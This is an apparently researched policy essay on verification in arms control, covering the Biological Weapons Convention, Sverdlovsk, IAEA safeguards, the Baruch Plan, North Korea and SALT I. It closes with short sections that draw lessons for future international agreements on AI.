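The convention does not provide for inspections, require declarations or set up an agency to check them. The negotiators accepted this partly because they thought a cheater would gain little. Many military planners considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable, since an infection takes days to develop and the wind can carry the agent back to the attacker. The United States had also already given up its own programme, which President Richard Nixon ended by decree in 1969 (Medical Xpress, 2016), and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

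The other reason the treaty had no inspections was that insisting on them would probably have prevented any agreement. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory in arms control generally. In 1969, Britain had proposed separating biological weapons from chemical ones so that at least one agreement could go ahead quickly. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale and were less willing to give them up.

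A ban without verification was a reasonable bargain given what governments knew at the time, but it depended on biological weapons remaining unattractive. Within a few years, genetic engineering offered ways to make bacteria resistant to treatment. The ban automatically covered the new technology, but the argument for not verifying compliance became weaker.

A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The procedure produced no impartial finding that Ukraine and the United States could use to refute the accusation, which Russia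 remained free to repeat.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that receive other states' ratifications. It also kept its own biological weapons programme and covertly expanded it for decades, according to Medical Xpress.

Much of the expansion took place within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government founded in the early 1970s to make vaccines and other medical products. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1974, Paul Berg's committee had asked biologists everywhere to defer experiments of that type because of the risk of accidents.

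Biopreparat was a good disguise because Article I allows vaccine factories. Western governments had suspicions but little inside information until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The programme's best-known accident had occurred thirteen years earlier. In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility in the city.

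The official explanation, tainted meat, was false but believable. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before 1917, and animals were dying south of the city that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, describing 96 human cases, 79 of them intestinal. Several of the scientists who later disproved it thought at the time that the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence.

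Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, tested the two explanations by working out where the victims had been. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team combined other sources during visits in 1992 and 1993: a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, grave inscriptions, notes from 42 autopsies, and several hospital lists. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the 68, as well as survivors or their families.

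The researchers removed three people from the list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. That left 66 deaths, and with the 11 survivors they found, there were 77 patients in all. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where each of these had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

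Five patients who were army reservists made it possible to date the exposure. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended classes at a base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so during the rest of the month. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after the wind had passed over them. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported evidence from autopsies that the victims inhaled the spores.

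One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases beside it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell only by a factor of four.

The scientists had convincing evidence that spores had escaped from the facility and that the official explanation was wrong, but they could not establish what the facility had been doing. Officials there told the Russian press that they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no escape. If the vaccine claim had been true, the release would have been an accident but not necessarily a breach of the convention. Evidence of the programme's purpose had to come from people who knew it, such as Pasechnik.

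An inspector might also have very little material to look for. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, so even at the upper end they would fit in a teaspoon. The range is wide because experiments on monkeys had given very different estimates of the lethal dose.

### The attempt to add inspections

The parties first tried to build confidence by agreeing in 1986 to share data about their permitted biological work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). These reports, known as confidence-building measures, are still in use, but they are politically rather than legally binding, and nobody checks them. In 1988 an editorial accompanying Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged the two superpowers to go further and open their declared biodefence laboratories to each other's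 scientists.

In 1991 a review conference, the meeting that parties hold about every five years, asked government experts to evaluate possible verification methods. The experts studied 21, including satellite images, declarations, inspections and sampling. They reported in 1993 that no single method would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol.

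By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put together a compromise text. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors from a new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to check whether the declarations looked accurate. A party that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a particular site or an unusual disease outbreak. The host state could have protected secrets by covering equipment or limiting what inspectors sampled.

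The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes to the text could not rescue it. The negotiations stopped.

The American government argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater. A state with a secret factory would not declare it, so inspectors would spend most of their time at honest laboratories. Even at a guilty one they might find nothing, because staff can quickly sterilise a tank and destroy a culture, then grow a new one from a tiny sample. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if it had enough food. A clean inspection report might also make a violator look respectable. Inspections could expose companies' trade secrets and reveal which diseases a country's defences could not handle.

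Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to catch every violator. A state that hid a large site would have to conceal it from satellites, defectors and its own employees, and the discovery of an undeclared site would itself be evidence of a breach. Intelligence agencies could also compare declarations with what they already knew. Under the protocol, investigators might have reached patients and autopsy tissue from the Sverdlovsk outbreak within weeks instead of thirteen years, though a hostile government could still have obstructed them.

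Experience in the 1990s gave both sides some support. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts denied everything, and the visitors could not compel them to explain. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, visited American sites in December that year. He later wrote that he had expected to find a secret weapons programme and came back convinced that none existed. An inspection that finds nothing can therefore still be useful, at least if the visitors see enough to be convinced.

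UN inspectors had much greater powers in Iraq, imposed by the Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War. They discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria, and could not account for a large part of it. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors had found their best lead by counting supplies rather than weapons. A state that makes its own growth medium, or needs only a little, would leave a much smaller discrepancy.

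The American objections were a stronger argument against claiming that inspectors could certify a country as free of biological weapons than against trying to make a large programme harder to hide. A small programme would probably have escaped the protocol, and might be enough to do great harm. But without the protocol, the parties had no routine means of detecting even a large one.

Genetic analysis can now help trace anthrax spores to a laboratory after an attack, though it cannot determine what the laboratory's director intended. Laboratories routinely compare the genome of an anthrax sample with a database to identify possible sources and exclude others, according to Medical Xpress. The FBI used this kind of analysis after somebody posted letters containing anthrax in autumn 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army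 biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

### The working group of 2023 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group may consider legally binding measures, but it decides everything by consensus. The conference gave it 15 days of meetings a year for four years and wanted it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

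The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, shows that even a successful outcome would be modest. Its main recommendation on verification was to create another working group, which would study compulsory declarations, inspections, investigations of suspected breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. The new group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, sixty years after the convention opened for signature. The parties would then decide what to do about verification.

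One of the draft's smaller proposals, which may be more useful in the meantime, encouraged states to test verification measures voluntarily with industry and send their findings to the new group. These trials could show whether inspectors can tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant without learning the company's secrets. Governments have argued about that for decades, often with little practical evidence.

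The December 2025 session ended without a final report (Guthrie, 2025). The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* records that states parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure at the annual meeting that followed.

The working group met again in February 2026. In a week, delegates raised the share of text with at least informal agreement from about 60 to 75 per cent, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), a report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. They remained divided over whether all verification measures must be legally binding. Combining binding and voluntary measures would let states start with the voluntary ones, but opponents could reasonably worry that governments would never move on to the binding ones.

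By the end of the August session the figure had reached 93.5 per cent. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a late compromise on what future verification talks may cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator said the new wording follows the structure of Article I, with separate paragraphs for prohibited activities, for agents and their quantities, and for equipment and means of delivery. Delegates could not agree on what inspectors should examine, but they accepted wording that their governments had already accepted in 1972.

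The percentage makes the talks look closer to completion than they are, because delegates agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they would later agree on the whole text. If they do not, no state has to honour any of the paragraphs. Delegates still disagree about trade sanctions and export restrictions, how much the annual meetings may decide, and whether future bodies must also work by consensus. The vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and either country can block it under the consensus rule.

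The American position is unclear. In a September 2025 speech, President Donald Trump proposed an AI-driven verification system for the convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) interpreted the speech as a possible end to more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Yet in August 2026 the American delegation was still questioning the words "legally binding" in the section on verification. Software might help inspectors compare trade records, publications and satellite images, but it would still need access to those records, and somebody would have to decide which results are suspicious.

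The drafting has also exposed an old mistake. Review conferences in 2011 and 2016 encouraged states to report on their cooperation "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or once every two years. The versions in the other five official languages had only the second meaning, and delegates had to work out from past practice what was intended. Staff turnover makes such problems worse. CBW Events estimates that only a handful of national delegates in February 2026 had taken the training on scientific advice offered before the 2022 conference.

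The final session will take place on 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, in his own reflections for CBW Events, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Using the Protocol would let states improve investigations of alleged use, but would do little to detect a state secretly making weapons.

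### What a purpose-based ban could do for AI

The convention suggests that drafters can write a lasting ban on a technology they do not understand, as long as they know which uses they want to prevent. For example, states could ban the development of AI systems for attacking hospitals without specifying how such systems work or how much computing power they need. They would not have to revise the ban whenever a new type of model appeared.

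A ban on hostile uses of AI, like any rule about aims, would miss accidental escapes. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same gap, as the vaccine explanation for Sverdlovsk shows. Biologists address accidents with separate laboratory containment rules, which apply whatever the purpose of the work. An AI treaty would likewise need to require that models be isolated during testing, alongside any ban on hostile uses.

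Checking the ban by taking an inventory would also be difficult, because bacteria, unlike uranium, multiply, and a developer can copy a model's weights without removing the original. A model that finds weaknesses in software may also be used for defence or attack, depending on the customer. The Iraqi case suggests counting supplies instead. For AI, these would be chips and electricity, which could reveal a large undeclared project but not its purpose.

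### Whether the convention built a norm

Many arms controllers think the convention succeeded in a different way, by making biological weapons disreputable. CBW Events points out that these weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit.

There is some evidence for this. No government now claims to have biological weapons or defends a right to them, although several large powers had programmes in the mid-twentieth century. The Soviet leadership went to great trouble to hide its programme, even though secrecy meant its armed forces could not display the weapons to deter anyone. When Yeltsin ended the programme, he could present this as keeping a promise his country had already made. Governments accused today deny the accusations rather than argue that such weapons are acceptable.

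But a state that only wanted to avoid retaliation would also keep its programme secret. The Soviet programme grew after the convention, and Iraq, which had signed in 1972 but not yet ratified, began producing biological agents in the 1980s. The American government believes that Russia and North Korea now have offensive programmes, which both countries deny. If other states are successfully hiding programmes, the convention's record looks better than it is.

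Biological weapons might also have remained rare without the convention. Nixon gave them up before it existed, and armies had practical reasons to prefer weapons with faster and more predictable effects. Nobody can observe the past fifty years without the convention, so its effect can't be separated from these other causes. It probably reinforced a reluctance that many governments already felt but failed to restrain at least one government that did not share it.

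A similar reluctance could support an AI agreement that prohibited uses almost everyone finds repellent. It would give much less support to limits on who may build the most capable models, because governments and companies are openly proud of building them.

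## Nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 five American advisers considered a ban on atomic weapons that would leave peaceful atomic energy in national hands. It resembled the later ban on biological weapons, but with inspectors to check compliance. The advisers decided that it would fail even with inspectors, and proposed instead that an international body own every mine and factory that could contribute to a bomb. Governments never agreed to this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 they accepted a more modest system, in which countries run their own nuclear plants and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no material goes missing.

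Nearly every nuclear bomb depends on plutonium or on uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a country has to concentrate the isotope in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and chemists then separate it from the used fuel.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the advisers. Their best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

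In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues describe how they first tried to design an inspection system. Work on atomic power and work on bombs are nearly identical until the last steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

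The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have mined and refined all uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and done all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could have done all other atomic work under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations. The advisers expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

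The Baruch Plan would have allowed only its proposed Atomic Development Authority to mine uranium. An inspector who found anyone else running a mine would have had proof of a violation, without needing to show what the ore was for. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, whether a laboratory's work is legal depends on its purpose.

The advisers knew that the science was changing quickly, but they thought a few facts were certain enough to base a plan on, mainly that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They wanted a system that would last a decade or two and that the Authority could adjust. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed".

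The Acheson-Lilienthal Report made at least two technical mistakes. It assumed that fusion, the process that powers the sun, would remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. This mistake would have done little damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, and the Authority would still have controlled the uranium.

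The other mistake could have been more serious than the wrong guess about future discoveries. The advisers believed that mixing in other isotopes would make both uranium and plutonium unsuitable for bombs while leaving them usable as fuel. This works for uranium, but weapons designers can use almost any mixture of plutonium that comes out of a power reactor. The plan would have given countries such plutonium under light supervision.

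### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

Baruch addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and added penalties for violations such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its staff (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He also proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the report.

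Baruch justified this by arguing that there would be little time for debate. He estimated that a government that seized an Authority plant might produce a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. This is an early estimate of breakout time. Barnard and colleagues had given a longer estimate, two or three years, for a government that took the fuel from a licensed power reactor.

Some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to TIME's *international faces to the sun*. Removing the veto would also have achieved less than Baruch implied, because if a great power resisted, other states could hardly punish it without going to war, and no voting rule would make such a war easier.

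The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his own plan on 19 June. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946) proposed a ban on making and using atomic weapons. According to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), states would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six.

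At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. He added that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions on violators.

The Soviet position later moved a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a Soviet scientific adviser warning in October that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the UN commission wanted more, and found in December that a ban could not ensure peaceful use unless it was part of a treaty with a comprehensive control system, according to a telegram published by the Wilson Center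 (1946).

Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, says it was a dead letter by early 1947.

### Why neither side would go first

The two plans put the same steps in opposite order. Under the American plan, the Authority would begin by surveying and taking over uranium, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole control system was working. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months, before any inspector could find out whether the Soviet Union was building one.

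Whichever step came first, one side would be exposed. Barnard and his colleagues assured their government that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position, because the bombs and factories would be on its soil. This was sensible advice for Washington, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Americans were rapidly demobilising their conventional forces and saw the bomb as their protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

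Even negotiating the plan risked helping other countries build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other delegations would need to understand the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

Smaller, simultaneous steps might have spread the risk more evenly, for example if the United States had destroyed some bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a group of mines to inspectors, but they probably would not have led to an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one four years later. Gromyko said much later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

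Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Because of this, and because nobody tried international ownership, the episode is poor evidence about whether such ownership can work. It is better evidence of how far officials will go when a technology frightens them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to hand the whole atomic industry to an international body, though on terms that protected its lead.

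### How nuclear safeguards work

States created the IAEA in 1957, and the NPT entered into force in 1970. The treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

The process starts when the government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building, preferably during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go.

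The plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It records what comes in and what goes out, and at intervals it stops to measure what is there. The agency calculates the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110. If it measures 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Some may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it. Statisticians work out whether the gap is larger than ordinary measurement errors would explain.

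Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors close containers with numbered seals that nobody can open and restore without leaving signs. Cameras film places such as the pools where power stations keep used fuel. If a seal is broken, inspectors can no longer assume that the contents are unchanged and have to measure them again, although the break does not prove theft.

Inspectors compare the plant's books with its reports to the agency, count items, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

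If a state's answers are inconsistent, the IAEA's director general reports to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can demand cooperation, and if it finds that the state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any permanent member can veto them, so Baruch's objection to the veto still applies at this last step.

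### Eight kilograms

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets its goals by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
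|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide powder | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

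A store might hold 20 sealed cans, each containing two kilograms of plutonium as oxide powder. A state would have to empty four cans to get one significant quantity. It could turn the powder into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so the agency wants to detect the loss within a month and inspects the store about that often. If the same plutonium were still inside used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, the state would first have to separate it, so an inspection every three months would be enough.

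The inspectors need to open only some of the cans, chosen at random. If four of the 20 are empty and an inspector opens nine, the chance of finding at least one empty can is about 93 per cent. A careful thief might instead take 400 grams from every can and replace it with something of the same weight, so inspectors also measure the radiation from some of the cans. If the seals are intact on the next visit, they can do fewer checks.

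In the same example, a government that emptied the cans the day after an inspection could have the metal parts before the next one. Inspections are meant to detect a theft soon enough for other states to respond, but it is doubtful that they can do so for the most dangerous materials.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is also a high threshold. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six, and critics of the IAEA argue that a skilled designer would need much less. The agency's figure allows for waste in manufacturing, and it helps that inspectors everywhere use the same one. A lower threshold would mean more inspections and more false alarms.

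Material accounting is harder at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen anything. Such plants need frequent accounting, and the agency also relies heavily on cameras and other monitoring there.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. IAEA staff regularly checked the fuel at its research reactors near Baghdad and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at the same research centre, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

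Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team that Iraqi officials had kept out of a site photographed trucks driving away with large magnets, while soldiers fired into the air. The magnets belonged to electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. The advisers of 1946 had worried about factories that worked on unknown principles, but Iraq hid its program for years using a well-known method that few people thought anybody would still choose.

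The accounts had been correct, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. The agency already had the right to request special inspections at other sites, but it had not used this right to look for hidden plants, and it had no reason to ask unless it suspected something.

Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had also tried to make a bomb from its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract enough highly enriched uranium from this safeguarded fuel for a single weapon before other states could react, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

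In 1997 the IAEA responded with the model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state may sign. A state with a protocol reports not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment, its exports of that equipment and its nuclear research plans. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a site and want to see another building there. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely from a building.

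These powers let the agency look for undeclared work as well as audit declared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline. Inspectors also lack the general right of search they had in Iraq.

A state may also stop cooperating. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants that were under safeguards. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The American government has since accused Iran of refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Without access, inspectors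 cannot account for the material there.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

In North Korea, the inspectors did detect a false declaration. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and allowed the first inspections in 1992, when it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The agency's chemists analysed samples and concluded that there had been several batches, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

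The IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it shut down its reactor and left about 8,000 used fuel rods under IAEA seals and cameras.

The agreement broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the NPT, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice because the rest of the notice period had run in 1993. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

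Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA estimates that a state can turn the plutonium in used fuel into bomb parts in one to three months. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, at least three significant quantities, and even a full notice period would have given other governments very little time to respond. A state could also build everything it needs while complying with the treaty and withdraw only for the last step.

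A longer notice period for withdrawal would help somewhat. Requiring equipment acquired under the treaty to stay under inspection after withdrawal, or go back to the supplier, would help more, but it would be difficult to enforce against a government that has just expelled the inspectors.

### The unequal bargain

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a bomb before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire one and accepts IAEA inspections, while the nuclear-weapon states let the agency inspect only what they choose to offer. In return, the non-nuclear states get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

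Article VI has no deadline, and the two sides disagree about whether the nuclear powers have complied with it. The nuclear powers have reduced the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. But nine states still had 12,241 in January 2025, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, and about 90 per cent of these were American or Russian, according to SIPRI figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

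Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not bind them. In 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device, made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Supplier countries responded by coordinating their export rules, which also affected states outside the treaty.

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA then checked its records against its remaining uranium. The treaty was one reason more countries did not build bombs, along with alliances, expense and a lack of interest. Inspections made it easier for governments to believe their neighbours'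 accounts, which gave them one less reason to start a weapons programme.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members review it roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail.

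The president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, produced four versions of a text and decided not to put the last one to the delegates. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the deadlock largely to a sentence in paragraph 15, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants.

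By then the text had lost much of its content. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut between the first draft and the fourth, including mentions of North Korea's weapons, a successor to the last American-Russian limit on arsenals, and criticism of states that enlarge theirs. The delegates also failed to keep a non-binding reference to human control of nuclear weapons, although that looks like the easiest prohibition to write among the proposed red lines for AI. Even with these cuts, they did not agree on the document.

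Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three failures came from a single regional dispute. The earlier two were over the Middle East in 2015 and a Russian-occupied Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022. He thinks review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That would make agreement easier, but Iran's case is also a dispute about inspections, so a review that set it aside would be a poor test of whether the system works.

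Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the treaty's obligations remain in force despite the failure, and inspectors do not need a final document to continue their work. But the failure damaged states' willingness to carry on with the bargain. Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. They will next review the treaty in 2031.

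### SALT I and the missiles with many warheads

The superpowers also negotiated limits on their own weapons. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, led in May 1972 to a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union 1,618, counting those under construction. The United States had 656 on submarines and the Soviet Union 740, and both could add some more if they retired older missiles.

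The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, so neither government had to let inspectors in. A missile silo is a large hole that takes months to dig, and a submarine has to leave its shipyard through open water.

By 1972, however, counting launchers was no longer enough to count warheads, because American engineers had found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970, two years before the agreement, and satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a nose cone.

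By the late 1970s the United States had 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles with three such warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each. These 1,046 launchers could now strike about 6,600 separate targets, up from 1,046, though the United States had not added any launchers. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, and its 308 largest missiles eventually carried ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all.

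The negotiators at least partly foresaw this. In 1970 both governments proposed bans on multiple warheads, but each proposed one that suited itself. The Americans, who had already tested theirs, wanted to ban further tests and send inspectors to check. The Soviets, who had not, wanted to ban production and deployment but remain free to test. The talks went ahead without a ban. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

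Later agreements fixed the counting rule. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules and allowed inspections of individual missiles. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The freeze on launchers slowed one part of the competition and got the two governments used to negotiating, but it also gave both a reason to put more warheads on each launcher. A compute threshold would give AI developers a similar reason to get more capability from each operation.

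### How well nuclear control compares with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the 1940s as a guide to AI because officials then faced a powerful and poorly understood technology, fast-moving science and a race between rivals. They also list many ways the comparison is poor. Private companies lead AI, its economic uses are far wider, its supply chain is harder to control without disrupting industry, and knowledge about it is less secret.

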